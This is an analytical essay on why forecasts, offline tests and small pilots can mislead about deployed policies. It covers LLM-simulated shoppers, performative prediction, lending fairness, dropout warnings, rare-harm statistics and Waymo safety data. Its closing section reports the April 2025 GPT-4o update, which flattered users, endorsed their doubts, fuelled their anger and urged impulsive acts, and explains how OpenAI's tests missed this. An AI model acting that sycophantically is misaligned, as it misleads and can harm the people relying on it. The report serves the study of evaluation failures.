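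Predictions of behaviour were the least accurate. Belief in climate change and action on it correlated only weakly (0.11) among the real participants, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. One prompt that invoked a psychological theory raised the model's correlation to 0.75. The simulated people acted on their beliefs much more consistently than real people do, so a message that changed their beliefs would also seem to change their behaviour.

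### Simulated shoppers and live experiments

Online companies can compare forecasts with many real results because they routinely run A/B tests, live experiments that show two randomly chosen groups different versions of a page. Predicting the direction of the difference between two versions is the same as ranking them.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing tests on a large shopping site. For each test, a language model imitated 1,000 of the customers who had taken part and predicted whether each would click on the old and new versions. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of the tests.

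The simulator predicted the direction correctly 70% of the time, but always predicting that the new version would win would have been right 57% of the time. The real results were also noisy, and the researchers estimate that two runs of the same live test would agree on the direction only 69% of the time. Because the 57% and 69% figures are so close, Hut and Masoero do not consider 70% clear evidence that the simulator can predict direction. The simulator was also overconfident. On a score that compares the predicted and real probabilities that a change helps, it got 0.70, while answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.75.

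The predicted effect sizes were much less accurate, with an average error several times the typical real effect. When Hut and Masoero sorted the tests into "launch", "do not launch" and "inconclusive", the simulated result matched the real one in 41% of cases, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

To correct this, the researchers simulated a period before each test, when every customer saw the old version. The simulated customers were too active, so the researchers used the real clicks to fit a correction, which they applied to the forecast. In 16 of the tests, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, and so the typical error by a factor of nearly nine. Real effects were mostly small, so any correction that shrinks the forecasts towards zero would achieve some of this gain, but it would do little to fix a forecast that had the wrong direction.

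Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) report better results in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*. Their simulated customers predicted the right direction in 15 of 20 tests of clicks and 16 of 20 tests of subscriptions. However, they left out tests whose real outcome was unclear, which makes the task easier. The figures also come from the best of several ways of asking the simulated customers, all compared on the same tests. In the best one, the customers rated both versions side by side. When they saw one version at a time, they were right in only 40% to 45% of tests. The paper cites 67% agreement over 47 tests for an earlier simulator, SimAB.

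The source of the profiles also seemed to matter, although the difference was only three tests out of 20. For clicks, forecasts based on detailed profiles of very active customers were right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a more representative set.

A simulator that is right 75% of the time can still be useful for choosing what to test. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 ideas would help, and the simulator correctly classifies three quarters of both the good and the bad ones. It passes 15 good ideas and 20 bad ones, so 43% of the ideas that reach a live test are good, compared with 20% without the simulator. The company loses five good ideas and still needs the live test to catch the 20 bad ones.

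Simulators can also underestimate effects. In Persson's *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), a model's uncorrected answers recovered only 39% of the real effect in an archive of headline tests from the website Upworthy. A correction based on human responses closed the gap. Since Hut and Masoero's simulator overestimated effects, a correction from one setting may make forecasts worse in another.

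### Ranking policies from past records

Teams that build recommender systems, which select the products or films a site suggests, also use past records to compare candidate systems. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual practice as a funnel in which offline estimates, which are easier to run than live experiments, remove most candidates and only a few go on to a live experiment. For this purpose, ranking the candidates correctly matters more than accurately predicting the size of each one's effect.

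An estimate can be poor at size and still good at order. Konishi and Ushiku (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, found that A/B tests can pick the wrong algorithm more often than offline evaluation does, although their estimates of each algorithm's performance are more accurate. The reason is that offline estimates of two algorithms use the same records, so they tend to err in the same direction. For estimates A and B,

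variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

In an ordinary A/B test, the two groups are separate, so the covariance between their errors is about zero. Suppose each live estimate has a typical error of 1 point and the better algorithm leads by half a point. The live test is then wrong about which algorithm is better about 36% of the time. If each offline estimate has a typical error of 2 points but the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the offline comparison is wrong 29% of the time. This assumes the offline estimates are unbiased, or equally biased. If one algorithm recommends products that the old algorithm never showed, the errors may not cancel.

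Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, used a large live experiment at the online retailer OTTO to test whether offline scores predict live results. They served several groups of customers from one model, with a different balance of offline scores for each group. Some offline scores tracked click rates, purchases after a click and units sold. Other companies would have to check which scores work for them. It is hard to find a count, across many companies, of how often estimates from past records give the same ranking as live tests.

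### Augur and the reaction to new policies

Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) tested *Augur*, a simulator of public reaction built at the payments company PayPal. Augur reads the documents that describe a planned change, creates simulated people with a stake in it and has them post and reply to one another. A language model then chooses one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. The researchers used 50 real product and policy changes, ten for each action, and compared the model's choices with what had happened.

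To test whether the simulation helped, the researchers gave four models either the decision's title alone or the title and the simulated reaction. They registered two criteria for success beforehand: an average gain of at least 6 percentage points, and, in most of the models, more answers corrected by the simulation than made wrong by it. The average gain was 5.5 points, and they reported that the simulation had not met the criteria.

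| Model | Correct from title alone | Correct with simulation | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84% | 80% | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 66% | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 56% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48% | 50% | 7 | 6 |

The simulation helped most where the model's predictions from the title were worst. It corrected about half of the wrong answers from both Opus and GPT-5.2, but Opus had only eight to correct and GPT-5.2 had 27. Khedar and colleagues explain that a simulated reaction adds little when a model can already infer the outcome, and may lead it to overthink a correct answer. Opus may also have had prior information about some outcomes, because the cases were public and the researchers had used the same model to help label them.

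But the pattern depends heavily on GPT-5.2. Gemma started almost as low as GPT-5.2 but gained only 2 points. Opus's score differed by 12 points between two runs under nominally the same conditions, so the half-point shortfall is weak evidence about whether the simulation works.

The simulated reactions were more convincing. In 16 cases with a record of the real reaction, they included 67% to 90% of the concerns people raised, depending on which model judged the match. The researchers did not measure how many simulated concerns never came up in reality. The simulations got the overall direction of the reaction right in 69% to 75% of cases, but predicting opposition every time would have been right in 69%.

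### Which standards the forecasts have met

The table compares the forecasts with what happened. The rain figures concern a test condition rather than a car's performance.

| Field | Method | Forecast | Real result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, artificial rain (Xia and colleagues) | Setting of the spray system | 50 mm an hour | 31.2 mm an hour | Rain 38% lighter than the setting |
| Climate messages (Li and Ji) | Models answer as each participant | Effects of 11 interventions | Effects measured in 62 countries | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
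| Marketing (Hut and Masoero) | 1,000 simulated customers per test | Better version in 67 tests | Forecast matched in 70% | 30% wrong; sizes far too large |
| Marketing (Benomar and colleagues) | Simulated customers rate both versions | Better version in 40 clearer tests | Forecast matched in 31 | Nine wrong |
| Headlines (Persson) | Uncorrected model answers | 39% of the real effect | 100% | 61% too small |
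| Product and policy changes (Khedar and colleagues) | Title and simulated reaction | One of five outcomes in 50 cases | Forecast matched in 50% to 80% | 20% to 50% wrong |

Offline estimates for recommender systems have the strongest evidence of ranking options correctly, at least within one company that has checked them against live tests. Simulated shoppers often get the direction of an effect right, but it is unclear how much better they are than a simple rule, and they have come close on size only after a correction from human data. The evidence does not show that simulated reactions to social policies reliably predict even the direction. Replayed conversations have done better on direction. OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5 models were right about the direction of nearly all large changes in the content of replies, although a few sizes were far off. Driving simulators may get direction,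 order and size right in narrow tests, but the survey of 235 studies does not show how often their assessments of a whole car are right.

### Errors that more data would cure

Hut and Masoero divide a simulator's error into two parts. If A is the effect the simulator would predict after simulating every customer,

forecast − truth = (A − truth) + (forecast − A)

The last term is sampling error, which shrinks as more customers are simulated. The first term arises because the model does not behave like the customers, so simulating more of them does not reduce it. Suppose the first error is 3 points and the sampling error is typically 1 point with 1,000 simulated customers. The combined error is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 points. With 100,000 simulated customers, the sampling error falls to 0.1 points, but the combined error is still about 3.0 points.

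More live data can reduce noise in the real result, which would make it clearer whether a simulator that is right 70% of the time has any predictive skill. The extra data wouldn't improve the forecasts unless the researchers also used it to correct them.

Correcting the first error requires different data. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and Sun (2026) contrast two approaches. Researchers can adjust the prompt or retrain the model until its answers seem interchangeable with people's, or they can collect some human answers and use them to estimate and correct the difference. Hullman and colleagues argue that the second approach can give valid estimates at a lower cost than a study of people alone, provided that its assumptions hold. One of Persson's conditions is that the people used for the correction are comparable to those in the forecast. For example,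 a correction learned from frequent shoppers may fail for people who have never used the site.

Other forecasts also have errors that more data of the same kind won't fix. If simulated rain is too light, simulating more miles will not correct it, but measuring rain can. More old images would not have revealed the file-format fault in the Toronto kidney model. Even a large, accurate set of records can't show how people will change their behaviour in response to a new policy.

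## When a policy changes the conditions it was tested in

A small live test can have the same weakness as old records, because it leaves most people under the current policy. If people behave differently once the new policy is in full use, even an accurate test can give a wrong forecast.

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a relation fitted to data from one policy may break down under another, because people adjust to the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique. His best-known example was the link between inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so a government might expect to create jobs by accepting more inflation. But the link depended partly on firms and workers not expecting the price rises. Once people expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs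 may not appear.

The critique applies more when a policy affects people who respond to it, such as borrowers, drivers and nurses. Old scans remain a good guide to what an obstructed infant kidney looks like, because a hospital's new software does not change the kidney.

### Data that depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave machine learning researchers a way to analyse such responses. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto other roads. In place of one fixed set of data they use D(θ), the cases and outcomes that result from using a model with settings θ. The model's average error in use, which they call the performative risk, is

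PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on case Z. The settings θ appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. A test on old records holds the data fixed and so captures only the effect on the predictions.

A model is stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so that retraining it on those data would return the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a neutral forecast of 50%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the chance of heads by one point.

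| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | Best on the old data |
| 72.2% | 72.2% | Stable |
| 75% | 72.5% | Optimal |

The optimal forecast is 2.5 points too high but has the lowest average squared error, because a higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, not to whether the model is best for the people it affects.

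### A forecast that prevents what it predicts

Suppose that ten of every 100 high-risk patients at the invented hospital would deteriorate without early treatment. A model forecasts the number of cases, staff work harder when the forecast is higher, and each predicted case prevents half a case. If engineers retrain the model on each round's results, then

next forecast = 10 − 0.5 × current forecast

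The first forecast, based on old records, is that 10 in 100 patients will deteriorate. Staff prevent five of these cases, so five patients deteriorate and the next forecast is 5. Staff then prevent half as many cases, so 7.5 patients in 100 deteriorate and the forecast rises to 7.5. The next forecast is 6.25, and the series settles near 6.7.

The first model was the most useful of these, but it would look the worst on a dashboard because it predicted twice as many cases as occurred. Correcting this apparent error harmed 2.5 more patients per 100 in the next round. The forecasts eventually settle and become accurate, but 6.7 patients per 100 then deteriorate instead of five. The hospital may still prefer this outcome if the extra treatment took specialists away from other patients, but it should choose it deliberately, not end up with it through scheduled retraining.

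The hospital could avoid the problem by forecasting how many patients would deteriorate *without* early treatment. That number stays at ten however hard staff work. To keep the forecast up to date, the hospital needs outcomes for untreated patients, but its lottery provides these only for borderline cases.

A prediction can also bring about the outcome it predicts, as in the radiotherapy example. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that ten borrowers in 100 would default at the ordinary rate, and that each predicted default causes 0.2 additional defaults. As the bank refits its model to the results, its forecasts rise from 10 to 12, 12.4 and 12.48, and settle at 12.5. The final model is accurate, but using it causes 2.5 extra defaults per 100 borrowers.

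### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. The constant γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the data or the model changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

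The hospital's forecast uses squared error, so γ and β are equal, and ε is 0.5. The forecast's distance from 6.7 therefore halves each round, from 3.3 to 1.7 to 0.8, and is about 0.05 after six rounds. If each predicted case prevented a whole case, ε would be 1 and the forecasts would alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

If people respond abruptly to a forecast, there may be no stable forecast. Suppose staff treat everyone early when the forecast is eight or more cases, and nobody early when it is lower. A forecast of eight or more then leads to two cases, and a lower forecast leads to ten, so no forecast comes true. Many organisations respond this way because they act only when a score crosses a threshold.

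The theorem also requires the error to have a well-behaved shape, and Perdomo and colleagues show by example that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Neural networks usually violate the condition on shape when the error is expressed in terms of their internal settings, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of their predictions.

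Training on data from several past models can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that this method reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. In the hospital whose forecast swings between 10 and 0, a model trained equally on data from both rounds would forecast 5. Five patients would then deteriorate, so the forecast would stay at 5.

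All these results assume that using the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fails if borrowers take years to learn how a score works, or if a recession starts between rounds.

### Lending rules that look fair in one round

A bank's lending decisions affect the credit scores it will see in later applications, because repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of this process to study two common fairness rules. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to two groups at the same rate, while equality of opportunity requires equal rates only among the people in each group who would repay.

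In their model, lending changes a group's average score by

Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that someone with that score gets a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in score that follows a loan.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank gains one unit from a repaid loan and loses four from a default, so it wants a chance of repayment of at least 80%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance, and 60 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

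| Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20%, the most profitable share | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.25 |
| 60% | +2.25 |
| 70% | −3.75 |

Suppose the other group is nine times as large, and 70% of its members have a 95% chance of repaying while the rest have a 40% chance. Under demographic parity, the bank earns the most by lending to 70% of each group. The rule would pass a fairness test in the first round because the lending rates are equal, even though the disadvantaged group's scores are about to fall.

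Liu and colleagues prove that either fairness rule can raise a group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them. If the bank is more cautious than the borrowers' interests require, as in this example, lending purely for profit never lowers a group's average score, but the bank can miss loans that would have helped borrowers. The researchers suggest trying to raise the group's future scores while limiting the bank's loss of profit, which requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers.

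Their analysis covers a single round and assumes that refusal leaves a score unchanged. They also ran simulations based on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, and the results agreed with the theory. However, they assumed how much scores would later change, so the simulations do not show what happened to real borrowers.

*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) simulates lending over many rounds and finds that a rule can meet equality of opportunity in every round and still fail it over the whole period. Suppose a bank lends to 50% of the good payers in each group in a cautious year and to 90% of them in a generous year. One group has 300 good payers in the cautious year and 100 in the generous year, while the other has 100 and then 300. Over both years, 60% of the first group's good payers get loans, compared with 80% of the second group's.

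Looking at only one round can also make a fair rule seem too expensive. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study when a rule that costs the lender more on old data costs it less after deployment. For example, suppose a bank just breaks even on a loan to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. If the applicant repays and the chance rises to 85%, the next loan earns the bank an expected 0.25 units. If the applicant defaults, the bank can refuse the next request. The first loan therefore adds 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2 units, of expected later profit, which a test on old data would not count.

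Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when such gains exist, and the fairness rule never reduces lending to either group, giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake even for the lender, because some fairer rule would have cost it no more and been at least as fair after deployment. They also warn that a lender that measures success by accuracy can appear to gain because borrowers default, fall to very low scores and become easier to classify. Like the 2018 study, theirs uses real credit scores but assumes how those scores change.

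### Wisconsin's school dropout warnings

Since 2012 Wisconsin's education department has run a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each middle school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), schools get a list of pupils with a green, yellow or red label beside each name. If the system works as intended, a pupil marked as high risk gets help and graduates, so the prediction turns out to be wrong.

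*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this happens. The model gives each pupil a probability of graduating, with a margin of about three percentage points either way. If even the top of that range is below 78.5%, the pupil gets the high-risk label. Pupils just above and just below the cut-off are almost alike except for the label, so any jump in graduation rates at that point is evidence of the label's effect. This is called a regression discontinuity design.

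| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

A five-point gain would be valuable, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect.

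The model ranked pupils well. About 97% of those it called low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it called high risk. It also underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. Successful prevention would produce this kind of error, but is unlikely to explain most of it. White pupils given about a 35% chance of graduating did so about 80% of the time. This gap of 45 points is far larger than the estimated effect of the high-risk label, which was about five points. The estimate applies to pupils near the cut-off, but the effect would have to be far larger elsewhere to explain the gap.

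Retraining is also slow in this setting. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, because the state had to wait to see who graduated. If schools' responses changed the data, the model would reflect the change only years later.

Perdomo and colleagues question whether the state needs individual scores. Five schools account for 10% of dropouts, and within a school, the available facts about a pupil add little to the prediction. They argue that choosing pupils by their schools and districts would raise graduation by at least as much as choosing them by individual scores. They warn that this may not hold in places with a different social make-up, such as New York City.

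Like any test that compares people in the same organisation, this design can also show an effect when help has only moved from one group to the other. Suppose a counsellor has a fixed number of hours and moves some from yellow-labelled to red-labelled pupils. If red-labelled pupils gain 2.5 points and yellow-labelled pupils lose 2.5, the study would report an effect of five points, even though the school's graduation rate had not changed.

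### Why a small pilot can miss effects of scale

The same problem arises at the invented hospital, where patients under both policies wait for one specialist. In the simple queue used earlier, the specialist can see three patients an hour. The incumbent policy sends two an hour, and the candidate would send 2.7. The table shows the average wait as the candidate handles more of the patients.

| Candidate's share of patients | Patients sent per hour | Average wait |
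|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 40 minutes |
| 5% | 2.04 | 42 minutes |
| 25% | 2.18 | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 2.35 | 72 minutes |
| 100% | 2.70 | 180 minutes |

A 5% pilot would reveal almost none of this delay. Random assignment does not help, because both groups of patients join the same queue and wait equally long. Even if the pilot correctly showed that the candidate is better at choosing patients for review, the hospital could still do worse overall once everyone waits three hours.

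People may also have little reason to adapt to a policy until it is widely used. In a simulation by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, loan applicants alter details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score, without becoming more likely to repay. Few applicants would do this if one bank used the score for 1% of its customers, but many might if every bank used it.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, measured an effect of scale directly. Their experiment in France offered young, educated job seekers help with finding work. Those who got help might take jobs that others would otherwise have found, so the researchers randomised twice. They first assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then chose at random who in each area would get the offer.

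This design lets researchers compare people without help in areas where many others got it with people in areas where nobody did. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of job seekers find a stable job in areas without the programme. In areas where half get help, 23% of those helped and 18% of the others find one. An ordinary trial inside those areas would show a gain of five points. But the average there is 20.5%, so the programme has added only half a point, and most of the apparent gain comes from jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without help.

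After eight months, job seekers who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who had not. The gain did not last, and part of it came from taking jobs that other eligible job seekers would have got, especially where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

### Tests by region and by time period

To measure the effect of full use, an organisation can give a whole region or school one policy and compare it with others that keep the existing one. The queue, the job market and staff habits then adjust during the test, so the result reflects those changes. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues describe a trial of this kind by the US Department of Education, which randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a dropout warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system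 had no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions.

Such tests need far more people, because patients in one hospital share its staff, building and local diseases. A common approximation for the amount of information is

effective number of patients = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of patients, m is the number in each hospital, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. With 20 hospitals of 10,000 patients each and a ρ of only 0.001, 200,000 patients provide about as much information as 18,000 assigned one by one. Adding hospitals helps much more than adding patients to the same ones.

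An organisation with only one site can alternate the policies over time, in what engineers call a switchback test. The whole hospital uses the candidate policy in some periods and the current one in others, in random order. Everyone present then faces the same policy, so the test can capture the longer queue.

In a switchback test, one period affects the next. In the example, about eight patients are waiting on average under the candidate and one or two under the incumbent. If the hospital goes back to the incumbent at midnight, it takes about seven hours to clear the extra patients, and their waits would count against the incumbent. Analysts can avoid this by leaving out the first hours after each switch. But the candidate's queue takes several days to reach its full length, so daily switches would still make its waits look too short. Monthly switches would solve both problems but give only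 12 periods a year, some of them in winter. A switchback test also cannot detect responses that take years, such as a change in which doctors apply to work at the hospital.

### Three ways to allow for the response

Defenders of early testing accept that policies change behaviour, but argue that testers can account for this by modelling the response, randomising whole groups, or widening use slowly and making a new estimate at each step.

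Modelling the response is the only one of these that an organisation can do before exposing anyone to the policy, and it is close to what Lucas wanted. It works well where the mechanism is simple, as with a queue, whose length depends on arrival rates and staffing. It works much less well where people have to change their minds or habits, and simulated populations have a poor record of predicting behaviour. Past data can sometimes fill the gap. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that learns the delayed effects of decisions from records instead of assuming a formula for them. The method needs records of people over a long enough period to show those effects, such as borrowers' savings years after a loan, and it can't learn about a response that no earlier policy provoked.

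Randomising whole groups gives the strongest evidence, but it requires many largely separate groups and enough time for people to adjust. School districts and hospitals can meet these conditions. The method doesn't work for a national credit score, because there is only one national market, or for an online assistant whose users share what they learn across borders.

Expanding use slowly suits policies that can't be split this way, but forecasts based on the early stages can be wrong. If the hospital extended a straight line through its waits at 5% and 25% use, it would forecast 92 minutes at full use, about half the true figure. It would do better to combine the measurements with a model of the queue, check that model at each stage, and take smaller steps as the specialist nears full capacity. Each stage also has to last long enough for slow responses to appear, which would take years in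 Wisconsin.

The organisation also needs to keep the incumbent policy in place somewhere, or it can't tell the new policy's effect from that of everything else that changed. Liu and colleagues (2025), who treat an automated decision system as a change to a whole institution, cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey after the state adopted risk scores for defendants. But they warn that such tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, which makes it hard to say how much of a fall in jail populations is due to the scores.

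## Whether a small release reveals rare, slow or uneven harm

A small release can also miss harms that don't depend on scale. Some are too rare to appear among a few hundred people, or take longer to develop than the trial lasts. Others affect a group so small that they barely change the average. Supporters of staged release therefore have to show that the early stages reveal harm before many people suffer it.

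### What a clean month proves

Suppose that each patient has the same chance p of suffering some harm, independently of the others. The chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance.

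At the 1% stage, the candidate model at the invented hospital makes decisions for roughly 100 patients a month. A month with no missed deteriorations therefore rules out only miss rates above about 3%, which is six times the incumbent's rate of 0.5%. A candidate that doubled the rate to 1% would still have a 37% chance of getting through the month without a miss.

Suppose the candidate causes a new kind of harm that staff would recognise at once, such as treating one patient on the basis of another's test results, and that this happens to one patient in 2,000. The hospital would need about 6,000 patients (3 × 2,000) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. That would take 60 months at the 1% stage, 12 months at 5% and 18 days at full use.

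On average, this harm affects one in every 2,000 patients treated, at any stage of the release. Starting small therefore doesn't prevent the first case, but it limits how many more occur before the hospital reacts. If staff need a month to trace the cause and roll back, they can expect five more cases at full use but only 0.05 at the 1% stage.

That protection lasts only as long as the stage. A hospital that spends one month each at 1%, 5% and 25% treats 3,100 patients before full release, which gives it a 79% chance of seeing at least one case. Most of that chance comes from the 25% stage, and very little from the 1% stage.

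### Harm that looks like ordinary bad luck

A single case proves nothing if patients were already suffering the same harm under the incumbent. The hospital then has to compare two rates, and the number of patients it needs under each policy is roughly

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. It gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction if there is none. The table applies the formula to a hospital that gives each policy half its patients.

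| Harm under the candidate (incumbent 0.5%) | Patients per policy | Length of test | Extra cases in the candidate's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,800 | 1 month | 24 |
| 0.6% | 88,000 | 18 months | 88 |
| 0.55% | 334,000 | 67 months | 167 |

The last column is the number of people harmed by the test itself before it detects the difference, d. It equals n × d, or about 16 × p(1 − p) / d, so halving the difference roughly doubles the number harmed. Stopping rules designed for repeated looks at the data can end a test early, but they help most when the difference is large.

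The 1% stage is too small to detect the smallest difference in a practical amount of time. Because the comparison group is so large, the candidate's group needs only about half as many patients as it would if the two groups were equal in size. That is still 169,000 patients, which would take 140 years to reach at 100 a month.

A full release without a test would cause the same 167 extra cases in less than three years. If the candidate lowered the rate to 0.45%, a large test would prevent harm while it ran. Small differences call for large trials, but that is not an argument against testing. Twenty such hospitals could finish the longest test in the table in about three and a half months if they assigned patients individually.

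### Miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock did the same calculation for road deaths in 2016. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their finding that a company would have to drive driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

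In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND argument, Strigini (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) points out that the calculation assumes the cars and their use stay the same throughout. Companies change their software and move into new cities, so old miles are weaker evidence about today's cars. Strigini also raises the ethics of transferring risk between present and future users, a choice any company makes when it learns by driving in public.

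Waymo's fleet has now almost reached the RAND figure. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Those rates imply about 182 injury crashes. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own intervals, gives a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, or a reduction of 79% to 85% if the human rate is exact. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about three such crashes instead of 58. Because there were so few,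 the interval for this reduction is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

The human rate is an estimate. Waymo raises it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, because it lacks good data on when people drive.

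TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an outside study that supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had none, the upper bound on their death rate would still be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about equal to the national rate. A single death would raise it to about 1.7. The national rate also covers a mix of roads that differs from city streets. The cars probably prevent deaths too, but this is an inference from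 the evidence on serious injuries.

A limited release could have shown the fall in injury crashes much sooner. Over 5 million miles, which Waymo's fleet now covers in under ten days, human drivers would have about 19 such crashes and Waymo's cars about three. Large differences in fairly common harms show up quickly, but it takes hundreds of millions of miles to detect a difference in deaths.

The averages also hide differences between places. In Waymo's figures up to March 2026, injury crashes were 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but only 62% below it in Los Angeles. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a warning from David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. It also cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University,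 who criticizes dashboards of totals because they can serve as publicity and make unusual failures seem less important.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after the update had passed a limited live test. The updated model showed what developers call sycophancy, a tendency to please users. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks missed the problem.

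OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users and with sensitive topics such as suicide and health. In the live test, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side replies, and their patterns of use.

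Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of them formally flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the quantitative results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

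The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure reached a very large number of people. OpenAI has not said how many were harmed.

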